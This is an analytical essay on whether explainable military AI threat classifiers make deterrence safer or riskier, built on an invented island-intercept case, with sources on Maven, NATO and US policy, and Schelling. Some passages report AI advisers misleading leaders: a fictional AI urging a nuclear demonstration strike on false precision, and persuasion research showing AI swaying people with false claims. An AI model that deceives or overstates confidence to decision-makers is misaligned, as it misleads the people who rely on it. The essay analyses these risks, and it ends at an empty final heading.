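# Explainable military AI, deterrence signalling and the risk of escalation

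## What an explanation is, whom it is for, and how states signal

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence to sort what their sensors pick up. Software processes radar tracks, satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted messages, and labels what it detects, for example marking a vehicle as a missile launcher or an aircraft as probably hostile. Officers and political leaders then act on labels they often cannot check. Some systems can give reasons for a label, while others return little more than a score.

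There is disagreement about whether that difference matters for peace between rival states. One view is that explanations reduce the risk of escalation, because they let people catch errors before anyone fires and help a state show a rival what it will and won't do. Another is that they matter little, because other factors decide how a crisis goes. A third is that they can increase the risk, for instance by giving people unearned confidence in a wrong rating. Few researchers have tested explainability and deterrence together, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields and is only partly relevant.

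### Deterrence, signals and escalation

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. It depends on what the opponent believes, so a state with excellent missiles and every intention of using them cannot deter a rival that doubts its ability or its will. States therefore send signals, which are statements or actions meant to change what another state believes about their intentions or abilities. Signals that a bluffer would find harder to send are more convincing than statements anyone could make. Misperception is a wrong belief about what another state intends or can do, and it can occur on either side.

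In an invented case, two states, the defender and the opponent, dispute an island. The defender has announced that it will intercept any military aircraft that comes within 24 miles. One night its radar detects an aircraft 60 miles out. The aircraft is descending, flying at nine miles a minute and not answering controllers' calls. An AI system rates it hostile, with a score of 0.87. The operator has four minutes before the aircraft reaches the 24-mile limit.

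If the defender sends up fighters, the launch is both a precaution and a signal. The opponent's commanders see the jets climbing, but not the 0.87 or the track history behind it. If the aircraft really was on its way to attack, the launch shows that the defender will enforce the line it announced, which is what the defender wants. If it was a patrol plane with a broken radio, the same launch looks like harassment or the start of something larger, and the opponent infers intentions that the defender never meant to convey.

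Writers on escalation usually distinguish three kinds, which Chernavskikh and Palayer define in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. It is inadvertent when a state's action leads to escalation the state did not anticipate, probably because the action crossed a rival's threshold. It is accidental when it follows from a mistaken or unauthorised act. The paper is about the path to nuclear use, but the distinctions also apply to smaller incidents. A government that shoots the aircraft down to raise the stakes escalates deliberately. It escalates inadvertently if it tells its fighters to lock their fire-control radar on the intruder, thinking this is routine, and the opponent treats the lock-on as an attack. A missile crew that fires on what turns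 out to be an airliner escalates accidentally.

Explanations affect each of these differently. The reasons behind the rating might reveal that the aircraft is an airliner. They would not help with the lock-on, because the error there concerns the opponent's threshold, not the aircraft's identity. A wrong rating can also contribute to deliberate escalation on false grounds. According to the SIPRI paper, a state whose assessments suggest that a nuclear attack is imminent may see a pre-emptive strike as its best option.

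### Decision-support systems now in use

A decision-support system is software that describes a situation, predicts what comes next or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to people. A single product can do all three. In the island case, a descriptive system would merge the radar and radio data into one track on a map. A predictive system would estimate where the aircraft will be in four minutes, or whether it is about to attack. A prescriptive system would propose which fighters to launch.

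The rating "hostile" partly describes the type of aircraft, which good enough sensors can determine, and partly predicts what the crew intends to do. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that predictive systems might excel at predicting outcomes governed by physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but may fail when they have to infer intentions from actions. If that is right, the score of 0.87 mixes a measurement with something closer to a guess, and one cannot tell from the number alone how much of each it contains.

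The best-documented system in service is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Defense Department. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on official demonstrations, press reports and unpublished company documents. Maven's computer-vision models find and label possible targets in live drone or satellite video, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. Human analysts are still responsible for checking the labels. The software can then propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike each target. Maven also includes large language models, and a former technology chief of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that these can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. The SIPRI paper expresses the most doubt about this kind of inference.

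Officials have confirmed how widely the US military uses Maven. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a program of record, a formal acquisition programme in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. Every US combatant command was already using Maven when he gave the order (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). At a conference in September, senior official James Mazol said the system had about 50,000 users in January and now had over 100,000, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). An agreement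 of 1 October then opened the system to all Marine Corps commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

NATO has its own version, which its communications agency finished buying on 25 March 2025 for use in the alliance's operational command (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). That August, the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), a NATO training body in Norway, was teaching selected staff to use it and called it the alliance's first AI-enabled warfighting command and control system.

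Maven is largely a tool for intelligence and targeting, and the strike figures come from open war. Cloud-Based Command and Control, an air-defence system, is closer to the island case. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, said in January 2024 that the system applies AI to a large number of data feeds and develops courses of action for leaders to choose from. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the system brings hundreds of air-defence radar and data feeds into one interface. NORAD's spokesperson has since said that the command also wants to broaden its use of Maven for homeland defence.

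The official figures give the numbers of users and targets, but they don't show how often a label is right or what reasons, if any, a user sees beside the yellow box.

### Explainability depends on the audience

The current interest in AI that can explain its outputs owes much to the military. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme on what it called explainable AI (Mohan, *Managing Expectations*, 2022). It wanted techniques that would let users understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI. Researchers had already been working on explanations for rule-based expert systems since the mid-1970s.

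Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues found that definition incomplete in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of some 400 works. They started from the dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make a thing clear. Which details matter, and whether they make anything clear, depends on the audience, so they added the audience to the definition. Given an audience, an explainable system produces "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". In one of their examples, an analyst can directly read logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, but a layperson may need charts to follow it. The same system can therefore be explainable to its engineers and opaque to the duty officer, meaning that the officer cannot find out the reasons for an output.

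*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, divides explainability into four principles. "Explanation" requires only that a system supply some evidence or reason with its output, even a bad reason. "Meaningful" requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation. "Explanation accuracy" requires that the stated reason correctly reflect what produced the output, which makes the explanation faithful. "Knowledge limits" requires that a system operate only in the conditions its designers intended and only when it is confident enough; otherwise it should flag that it has no reliable answer. In the report's example, a bird classifier given a photograph of an apple reports that it can find no bird. In the island case, the equivalent might be a new kind of drone that was absent from the training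 data. A system that followed the principle would report that the track matched nothing it was trained on, while a worse one would display "hostile, 0.55".

Either an explanation or the decision it explains can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose the screen gives the steep descent as the main reason for rating an aircraft hostile. The aircraft may be hostile, but the score came from a quirk of one radar site, so the rating is right and the explanation is false. Or the descent did drive the score, but the aircraft is an airliner that has lost cabin pressure, so the explanation is accurate and the rating is wrong. The second case is the one where an explanation could save lives, because an operator who sees the word "descent" can think of innocent reasons for it.

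Both works are mainly about civilian uses such as loans and medicine. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list the people who want explanations: domain experts, developers, managers, regulators, and users affected by a model's decisions. They do not include hostile governments, the most important audience for deterrence.

### Four audiences for one rating

The operator has four minutes to decide whether the rating is right. A useful explanation names the few features that raised the rating most (the speed, the descent, the radio silence, a resemblance to earlier attack runs) and any evidence against it, such as a track that began on a civil air route. It also shows which sensors supplied the data and whether the case is of the kind the system was developed to handle. Ideally the operator can test each item, by calling on another frequency or looking at a second radar. The explanation also has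 to be short because, according to the SIPRI paper, even users who fully understand a system's logic may be unable to assess its output when time is tight or the data complex.

A head of government on the telephone needs to know how often ratings like this one have been wrong in similar conditions, whether any independent source agrees, what innocent explanations for the aircraft remain possible, and what the country loses by waiting another two minutes. The aircraft's rate of descent is of little use to her. Much of what she needs comes from test records and officers' judgement, so even a perfect explanation of why the model gave 0.87 would not provide it.

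An ally may have its own radars and its own fighters on alert. It has to decide whether to support the defender, in the air that night or in public the next day, and it wants evidence to compare with its own: the raw track, the times and the known faults of the sensor. The obstacle is getting permission to share this evidence. CSIS observes that deciding what one state may disclose to another is notoriously slow, and Maven has a feature meant to speed it up. Marijan (2025) writes in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, that it remains unclear how far governments will open their military AI even to allies.

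The opponent's commanders already know what orders the crew has, which is what the operator most wants to find out, but they have no view of the defender's side. They must work out from the climbing fighters whether the defender is enforcing its announced line, has made a mistake, or is using the incident as a pretext. They could not determine this from the operator's list of features. A useful explanation for the opponent would identify the conduct that set off the launch, state how far the response will go, and make clear what the crew can do now to end it.

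The opponent could not get the operator's explanation anyway, because it is on a classified screen and the defender has good reasons to keep it there. The list reveals the range at which the radar can measure a descent and which behaviour keeps a score low, so a crew planning a real attack would fly accordingly. Phillips and colleagues warn that a meaningful explanation may expose a system's vulnerabilities by revealing its inner workings, and that several explanations together can reveal more than any single one. Marijan warns that too much openness about how a military system functions might show malicious actors how to poison its data or interfere with it. The opponent also may not be able to believe whatever the defender does release, because the defender has a motive to mislead.

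A borrower refused a loan is the nearest civilian equivalent to the opponent's pilot, because each is the person the decision affects. Banks worry that explanations will reveal their methods, but they do not usually expect borrowers to respond with force.

### Rules in advance and reasons afterwards

Months earlier, the defender could have supplied much of what the opponent needs. Deterrence has to work before the act, so explaining a rule in advance serves a different purpose from explaining a decision afterwards. If the defender has said that it intercepts military aircraft that come within 24 miles without answering the radio, the opponent's crews know how to avoid interception. A statement the next morning about why the fighters went up can calm or inflame an existing quarrel, and at best the opponent also learns the rule for next time.

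Phillips and colleagues draw a related technical distinction. A global explanation approximates how a whole model behaves, while a local one accounts for a single output or a small group of them. The announced rule differs from a global explanation because it governs the people who act on the score, so the defender can announce it without explaining the classifier at all. But the classifier's scores may depend on factors outside the rule. If the model has learned to give weight to the airfield from which an aircraft took off, a crew that keeps to the announced conditions may still be rated hostile. If officers act on that rating, the opponent will conclude that the announcement was a lie. Local explanations are also a limited guide to future scores, since learning that the descent raised this score does not guarantee that a level flight would have passed.

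A counterfactual explanation does some of both jobs. It gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output, for example that the system would have rated the aircraft harmless if the crew had answered the radio. Phillips and colleagues note that such explanations need not reveal a system's inner workings. This looks close to ideal for the opponent, because it provides both a reason for the rating and an instruction for avoiding it. But it also makes the system easier to evade, since a crew that means to attack will now answer the radio.

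### Transparency, predictability and reliability

People debating military AI often use the broader term "transparency" to cover explainability. Marijan treats explainability, predictability and reliability as different dimensions of transparency, and distinguishes what a force's own operators can know about a system from what outsiders can know.

A state can disclose that a system exists without explaining its outputs. Marijan writes that Israel has provided little information on how its target-generation and decision-support systems in Gaza work, while arguing that it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement. Disclosure can also mislead. After Stanley demonstrated Maven to the public in March 2026, a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers had wrongly come away believing AI was running the war in the Middle East. A rival government watching the video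 could make the same mistake.

Predictability is the ability to foresee what a system will do. An operator who has watched it rate a thousand tracks may be able to predict the next rating without knowing the reasons for it. Reliability is how consistently the system performs as it should, which here means rating hostile aircraft, and only hostile aircraft, as hostile. An opaque system can be highly reliable, while a fully explainable one can give faithful reasons for every rating and still be wrong half the time.

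The opponent probably benefits most from being able to predict the defender's conduct, which depends on rules and officers as well as on software. If a defender had kept strictly to its announced line for ten years, its rival would be able to predict its conduct even if nobody, including the defender's own engineers, could explain the classifier's scores. It is harder to say how long this would last, because ten years of familiar traffic are weak evidence of how the classifier will rate an aircraft unlike any it has processed before.

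## The case that explainable systems make deterrence safer

Suppose the aircraft approaching the island is a patrol plane with a broken radio, and the system rating it hostile at 0.87 gives no reasons. The officers on duty cannot test the rating because they don't know its basis. With four minutes left and a possible attack coming, they send up fighters. The opponent's government telephones to ask why. The true answer is that a computer produced a high number, but the opponent learns nothing from this about what its crew did wrong or what the defender wants. It can see only armed jets closing on a routine patrol, so it sends up its own fighters. The defender's system now has more aircraft to rate, and unlike the patrol plane, these are behaving aggressively.

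People who think explanations make deterrence safer believe a state could break this chain in two places, before the launch and in the telephone call afterwards. Catching mistakes before launch is more valuable than it looks, because attacks are rare. In an invented example, one unidentified approach in a thousand is an attack, and the system flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless flights. In 100,000 approaches, it correctly flags 99 of the 100 attacks but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless flights, so about ten in eleven hostile ratings are false. Even a very accurate classifier would mostly raise false alarms in peacetime, and an operator who sees only a score has little else to help tell them from real attacks.

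A government that relies on human analysts can ask them what worried them and tell the opponent as much of it as it likes. If an AI system gives a high threat rating and nobody in the government knows why, the government can't do this, even if it wants to calm things down. It could release the radar track, but it couldn't say which part of the track led to the high rating.

Proponents of this view argue from invented scenarios, published doctrine and the general literature on automation.

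### A carrier deployment that Beijing cannot read

Nishank Motwani, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a larger scenario in *How AI Will Impact Deterrence* (2024), an article for The National Interest. An American AI surveillance system tracks Chinese military exercises in the South China Sea, classes them as the prelude to an attack on Taiwan, and recommends sending carrier groups to deter it. American leaders accept the recommendation because the system has processed far more data than people could. Beijing sees the carriers but can't be sure whether they are a response to its exercises or have some other purpose. It also doesn't know how Washington reached the decision, what it intends, or how much of the judgement came from a machine. Motwani thinks this would amplify misperception and make it harder to stop a spiral towards fighting.

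He leaves open whether the system was right, but the effect of the deployment depends on it. China's leaders know whether they are planning an attack. If they are, they can easily guess why the carriers came, and the deployment may deter them without any explanation. If they are only holding exercises, they have no obvious explanation for the carriers and might reasonably decide that Washington is using the exercises as cover for a build-up it wanted anyway. So the opponent's confusion is worst when the rating is false, which is also when a good explanation to the American user could have prevented the deployment. If analysts had learned that the system was reacting mainly to, say, civilian ferries gathering in a few ports, they could have checked whether the ferries gather there every year.

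One reply to Motwani is that foreign governments have never been able to see how Washington makes decisions, and that carriers sent on the advice of human analysts would puzzle Beijing too. The reply seems largely right about Beijing's difficulty in working out why the carriers came. Motwani's scenario is more persuasive about the American side, where leaders who defer to a system because it has so much data have no way of noticing that it is wrong. China's leaders also have decades of experience in reading American officials and very little in reading American software, so their experience helps them less if they don't know whether officials or software drove the decision.

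Motwani argues that no technical fix, including explainability, can remove the insecurity of states that cannot know each other's intentions. At best, he thinks, wide adoption of AI would leave perceptions about where they are now. He also expects AI to reinforce existing bias, making leaders who already regard a rival as malign more certain that its forces are there to attack. An explanation drawn from the same biased data would presumably add to that certainty.

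### What an opaque rating hides from its user

SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer make two arguments about how opaque systems affect the people who use them. First, opacity can hide details that might have made a leader hesitate, so the leader acts on a cruder picture than the evidence supports. Second, it can make automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without scrutiny, harder to resist. Armed forces have long had this problem, but as systems come to rely on machine learning, operators find it harder to follow and challenge their reasoning. On this account, people still make the decision but lose the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

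The two effects probably reinforce each other. An officer who cannot see that context is missing has no particular reason to doubt the output, and without that doubt won't look for the context.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article on missile warning for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat. AI may detect launches well, but judging the threat takes political and military context that a system may lack. The system's assessment could influence leaders even though it does not account for important uncertainties.

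Some of the detection tools she describes are well suited to explanation. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Another method would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. An officer can understand an explanation such as "too slow for any known missile" and check it against a second sensor. Measurements like these could not establish whether a rival intends to attack, a question Chernavskikh and Palayer would call a mystery rather than a puzzle.

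*AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, describes a fictional crisis in which an AI called Prometheus advises a president to carry out an underwater demonstration strike with a tactical nuclear weapon. It puts the projected deterrent effect at 73.7% and the risk of escalation at 14.2%. The AI is choosing the signal as well as assessing the threat, and the president cannot tell how far the 14.2% rests on historical precedents, on wargames or on a model of the rival's behaviour. The article recommends transparency, combined with agreed values and training, so that leaders can examine the assumptions and biases behind an output and notice if an adversary has manipulated the system. In this case, an explanation could be most useful for showing how little evidence supports such a precise estimate, since no state has ever tried such a strike in a crisis.

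### When two states mean different things by deterrence

A system can also get every fact right and still misinterpret a move. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that this is a particular danger between Russia and the West because they understand deterrence differently. In Western usage, deterrence centres on a threat to respond to an attack. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" and covers active and preventive measures, military and non-military, in peace and war. Western governments tend to prefer transparency, whereas Russia's 2024 policy on nuclear deterrence calls for keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

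If Russia disperses mobile missile launchers during a dispute, its officers may see this as a way to restrain the other side and keep the crisis small. A Western system whose designers assumed that deterrence consists of threats, and that physical preparations point to an attack, would rate the dispersal as the first stage of an offensive, even though the system was working as designed. Zatsepina worries most about this kind of inadvertent escalation. She expects fast, opaque systems to amplify it because they build in one side's assumptions where nobody can easily inspect them. A Russian system could misread NATO in the same way.

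Whether an explanation would help depends on who reads it. If the screen shows that the dispersal raised the threat score, an analyst who knows Russian doctrine may recognise a familiar deterrent move. A colleague who shares the designers' assumptions will think the reason is good. The explanation identifies the dispersal but not the assumption that made it look threatening.

Explaining things to the other side is harder still. A government that treats ambiguity as part of deterrence is unlikely to volunteer its own reasons. Russian strategists write about "reflexive control", which means shaping how an opponent sees events so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. Leaders used to this idea may see an American explanation as an attempt to manipulate them in the same way.

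Zatsepina draws on official doctrine, leaders' statements and other scholars' writing, and makes no empirical claims about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making. She accepts that AI could in theory stabilise a crisis, but only if the algorithms are transparent and both sides agree on protocols and trust each other. Rivals seldom meet the last two conditions, so even on her account transparency alone would not be enough.

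### Which links an explanation could break

| Link in the chain | Who needs the explanation | What might do the job instead |
|---|---|---|
| The system rates a harmless move hostile | Developers, before any crisis | Wider testing, better data |
| Leaders cannot test the rating | The user | An independent sensor or source |
| Leaders respond | The user | A rule requiring several people to approve |
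| Leaders cannot say what they responded to | The user, then the opponent | A rule announced in advance |
| The opponent sees aggression and answers it | The opponent | A hotline call, visible limits on the response |

Most of the argument that opacity is dangerous concerns the system's user, and there the inference is fairly direct. The last step, which concerns the opponent, is weaker. Motwani blames AI's lack of explainability for leaders' difficulty in interpreting their counterparts' intentions, but Beijing would be just as puzzled if every American officer had a perfect explanation on a classified screen. Explanations to the user help the opponent only indirectly, by preventing some mistaken deployments and by giving the user's government material for an account it could choose to share. The opponent might not believe that account, and whether it does may depend on earlier agreements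 between the two governments.

Most of what Chernavskikh and Palayer propose belongs in the right-hand column, which is awkward for this position. They suggest cross-checking information from several sources and systems, training operators to challenge recommendations, requiring several layers of human authorisation before any nuclear use, and setting up hotlines and notification regimes between states. A defender of explanations can answer that cross-checking works better when outputs come with reasons. If two systems disagree, the operator needs some basis for choosing between them, and if they agree, an explanation that lists the inputs might reveal that both took their data from the same faulty radar.

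Time pressure is a strong objection to the argument in the island case. It is a weaker one in Motwani's case, because carrier groups usually take days to arrive and analysts could spend those days studying the reasons. Missile warning is the hardest case, above all for Russia and the United States, which keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes.

### Whom NATO and the United States have in mind

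NATO's 2021 AI strategy committed its members to six principles of responsible use. Under one of them, "Explainability and Traceability", AI applications "will be appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures, with verification at NATO or national level. The allies kept all six when NATO revised the strategy in 2024. The principle doesn't specify who has to understand an application, or how well, but the verification clause suggests testers and officials inside the alliance. NATO's board for putting the principles into practice also aims to build trust with publics and innovators, according to NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022). The 2021 strategy describes opponents as actors who may exploit defects in allied AI or spread distrust of it. NATO wants to protect its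 systems from them and has no plan to explain anything to them.

The US Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them, "traceable", requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods and data sources be auditable. Here too the audience is internal, and it is unclear how much weight the principle still carries. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War (2026), and ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. Under the heading "Responsible AI", the strategy rejects models with ideological "tuning" and requires contracts to permit any lawful use, but it neither repeats nor repeals the demand for traceability. Defense One (2026) described the change more broadly, counting "responsible AI" among the obstacles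 Hegseth wanted to remove. Hegseth does write that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

In June President Trump replaced the previous administration's policy on AI in national security with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but doesn't require explanations. The closest requirement is controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An officer could meet that requirement by switching off a classifier after it had rated three airliners hostile, without learning why. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how their people use AI, so they may have to answer for ratings that nobody can explain to them.

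Officers may also have less opportunity to question a rating. US targeting doctrine approved in April foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In such a system, people might not question a rating until the response to it had begun. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

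Only one line in Hegseth's strategy connects deterrence with anything resembling explanation. Project Grant, a Department of War intelligence project, is supposed to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth doesn't specify who will interpret the results. Most likely, American officials want to apply pressure and measure how a rival reacts, in which case the project would help them understand the rival but have little to do with making the United States easier to understand.

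## The case that explanations can weaken deterrence or add to the danger

An operator who sees only "hostile, 0.87" has good reason to hesitate because she doesn't know where the number came from. She may stop hesitating if the system adds that the aircraft is descending as earlier attackers did, that its crew hasn't answered four calls, and that it took off from a base that houses strike squadrons. But all three statements could be true of a patrol plane with a broken radio, and the rating is no more accurate than before.

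Critics worry about this effect on the user. They also worry that explanations that reach an opponent might show it how to evade the system, or remove an uncertainty that was keeping it cautious. These arguments draw mostly on research about persuasion, game theory and nuclear strategy, and little of that research deals directly with explainable AI.

### Surer without being right more often

In the invented figures used earlier, a hostile rating is right about 9% of the time. How far an explanation should move that figure depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it accompanies a true rating divided by how often it accompanies a false one. If the system can write an equally good paragraph in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the officer should stay at 9%. If a particular reason appears with 80% of true ratings and 20% of false ones, the ratio is 4 and the figure rises to 28%. Good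 prose may still sway the officer a great deal, although it doesn't affect this calculation.

Psychologists call one version of this mistake the illusion of validity: people overrate their ability to predict from data when the data fit a coherent story. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) describes a study by Scott Plous in which people rated a nuclear war following a clash between the Soviet Union and NATO as more likely than a nuclear war in general. The first cannot be more likely, because it is one case of the second, but it came with a coherent story. The paper also cites simulated wargames in which overconfident players attacked more often because they expected to win.

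In a 2026 essay for CISS, a think tank in Islamabad, Syed Ali Abbas argues that AI could weaken deterrence by making war look more calculable than it is. Leaders hold back partly because they can't tell how a war would go. A system that turns contradictory reports into rankings and percentages may convince them that they can, even though the rival's response is no easier to predict. He cites an experiment in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google considered 640 possible military interventions. The estimated chance of victory and domestic support had roughly twice as much influence on their recommendations as casualties, costs and foreign condemnation, so an inflated estimate of victory could heavily skew those recommendations toward intervention.

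In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, a policy brief on nuclear strategy, Calabria (2026) fears that overconfident leaders will overestimate how vulnerable an enemy's forces are to a first strike. He adds that as AI systems make fewer routine errors, they may also become better at misleading people.

Both men argue from plausible psychology and don't measure anyone's confidence. They are writing about AI advice in general. Abbas mainly objects that a ranking or a probability conceals the uncertainty behind it, which a good explanation would reveal. His essay supports explanations that list doubts at least as much as it counts against explanations that sound convincing.

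The best evidence that an argument can persuade without being accurate comes from civilian research. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations, in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds on British policy questions or, in the last experiment, to get them to give money to charity. Elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Each group's persuasiveness depended closely on how many checkable claims it made, and rather less on how many accurate ones. The people being persuaded were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up (a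 correlation of 0.05).

Unlike a threat classifier, the AI had instructions to persuade, and a mistake by the participants could not bring down an airliner. A typical policy conversation also took 14 minutes, more than three times as long as the operator has. The experiments more closely resemble an analyst at headquarters questioning a language model about a rival's intentions, and the finding about false claims is worrying in that setting. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that helps little in a crisis that may last only an evening.

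Shorter explanations might help. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than specially coached debaters. But it still matched them, so a brief false explanation can mislead people too.

McDermott recommends asking explicitly why one might be wrong, and designers could build that question into the display. The screen would show the descent and the silence, but also that the track began on a civil air route and that ten in eleven such ratings are false. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, makes a related case for using AI to map many plausible routes of escalation instead of predicting one. However, a long list of routes could make leaders think it is complete.

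Leaders can also avoid doubts they don't want to hear. McDermott writes that when Jimmy Carter was deciding whether to try to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, he held the decisive meetings when he knew that Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state who opposed the rescue, could not attend. Ignoring a column of counter-evidence on a screen takes less effort than that. Experiments on over-reliance can test whether operators make good use of such a column.

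### What an attacker learns from the reasons

Suppose that after the incident the defender tells the opponent that its system reacted to the descent, the unanswered calls and the base of departure. The next attacker can fly level, answer the radio and take off from somewhere else. Before the disclosure, the system rated 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless flights as hostile, so a hostile rating was 99 times as likely for an attack. If attackers learn to imitate harmless traffic perfectly, the system flags 1% of each, and a hostile rating no longer helps the officer tell them apart. The opponent can also send harmless aircraft showing the same signs, setting off alarms until the defender's officers stop believing the system.

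One defence, from game theory, is to choose at random which silent aircraft to intercept. Schelling (1959) notes in *Randomization of threats and promises*, a RAND Corporation paper, that players in games of pure conflict randomise to stop the adversary from working out their "mode of play". If the opponent gains 1 from an unchallenged probe and loses 4 from an interception, it can expect to lose by probing once the chance of interception exceeds one in five. The defender could publish those odds without revealing anything about its radars.

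However, the two states' interests partly overlap, since both would lose from an accidental war. Random interceptions would also affect harmless crews, who could do nothing to avoid them.

A better defence of announcing thresholds distinguishes limits on conduct from clues to intent. If the defender wants to keep aircraft outside 24 miles, an aircraft that turns back at 25 miles because of the 24-mile rule has done what the defender asked. Radio silence, however, is only a clue to what the crew intends, and a crew can start transmitting without changing its plans. A defender can therefore announce limits on conduct fairly safely but should be much more careful about revealing the clues it relies on.

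The opponent could still fly to 25 miles every night with more aircraft each time, wearing out the defender's crews without breaking the rule. There seems to be no public evidence of how a rival's forces behave after learning what a military AI system reacts to, so any estimate of the problem's size is a guess.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Some strategists think uncertainty is useful in itself. The classic argument is in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). A nuclear-armed state can't easily deter small acts of aggression by threatening all-out war, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal and the opponent knows it. But it can credibly create a risk of war that it does not fully control. Similarly, a man in a rowing boat won't be believed if he threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, but he can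 give the companion a reason to row by starting to rock the boat.

In a purer example, Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that he can't stop. It spins once a day, with a known probability of provoking total war, until the Russians meet his demands. If the risk is 1% a week, the chance of war over a year is about 41%. If the opponent values the island at 10 and would lose 1,000 in a war, each week of holding out carries an expected loss of 10, equal to the value of the island.

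Schelling thought real crises work in a similar way, though they contain no such box. In his account, false alarms, panic and misread intentions become more likely when the Soviet Union acts aggressively and less likely when it relaxes, so Soviet leaders have to consider the risk of an unintended war when deciding whether to act aggressively. Among the possible sources of chance he lists "processes that we do not entirely understand". An opaque classifier connected to an air-defence force seems to be one. On this reasoning, a defender that makes its system explainable, and so catches more mistakes, lowers the risk of accidental war and thereby weakens its threat.

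The analogy with the box is weaker than it looks. The Russians in Schelling's example know the odds and know what will stop the wheel, and only the outcome is uncertain. The opponent of an opaque classifier may know neither. What deters it is also the difference that its own behaviour makes to the risk:

incentive to hold back = (risk of war if it presses − risk of war if it holds back) × loss from war

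Mistakes that can start a war whatever the opponent does weaken deterrence, because they make holding back less safe. Suppose the risk of war is 1% if the opponent holds back and 2% if it doesn't, and the loss from war is again 1,000. Holding back reduces the opponent's expected loss by 10. If explanations help officers recognise harmless patrol planes, and the risk when the opponent holds back falls to 0.2% while the other risk stays at 2%, holding back reduces the expected loss by 18.

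Schelling's argument holds for mistakes that become more common only in a crisis the opponent has created. Those mistakes make it riskier for the opponent to create a crisis, so removing them would remove some deterrence. However, they are just as dangerous to the defender, and Schelling himself wrote that as a general rule one wants to keep the likelihood of inadvertent war to a minimum.

Later writers have questioned how well the mechanism works with real leaders. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott argue that human emotions bring chance into nuclear bargaining in ways that a rational weighing of costs and benefits does not predict. In an article for the US Army War College, Seibt (2026) writes that such a threat might help deter an attack on Taiwan but is precarious because it relies on Chinese leaders' calculations and assumptions.

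### Vague red lines

Governments also leave their red lines vague on purpose. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization*, quotes the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons "in extreme circumstances" and that these "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". A reader can't tell whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count. An opponent that knew the exact line would know how much it could do without risking a nuclear response, so keeping the line vague may make it stop earlier. But an opponent may also cross a vague line without realising it, which is how inadvertent escalation starts.

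If a defender explained each of its responses to the opponent, a vague red line would gradually become exact. After explanations for twenty launches, the opponent could work out fairly well what the defender will tolerate. Explanations that only the defender's own operators see do not have this effect, so a government can stay vague towards its rival and still require its software to produce explanations.

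### Perimeter and how much to disclose

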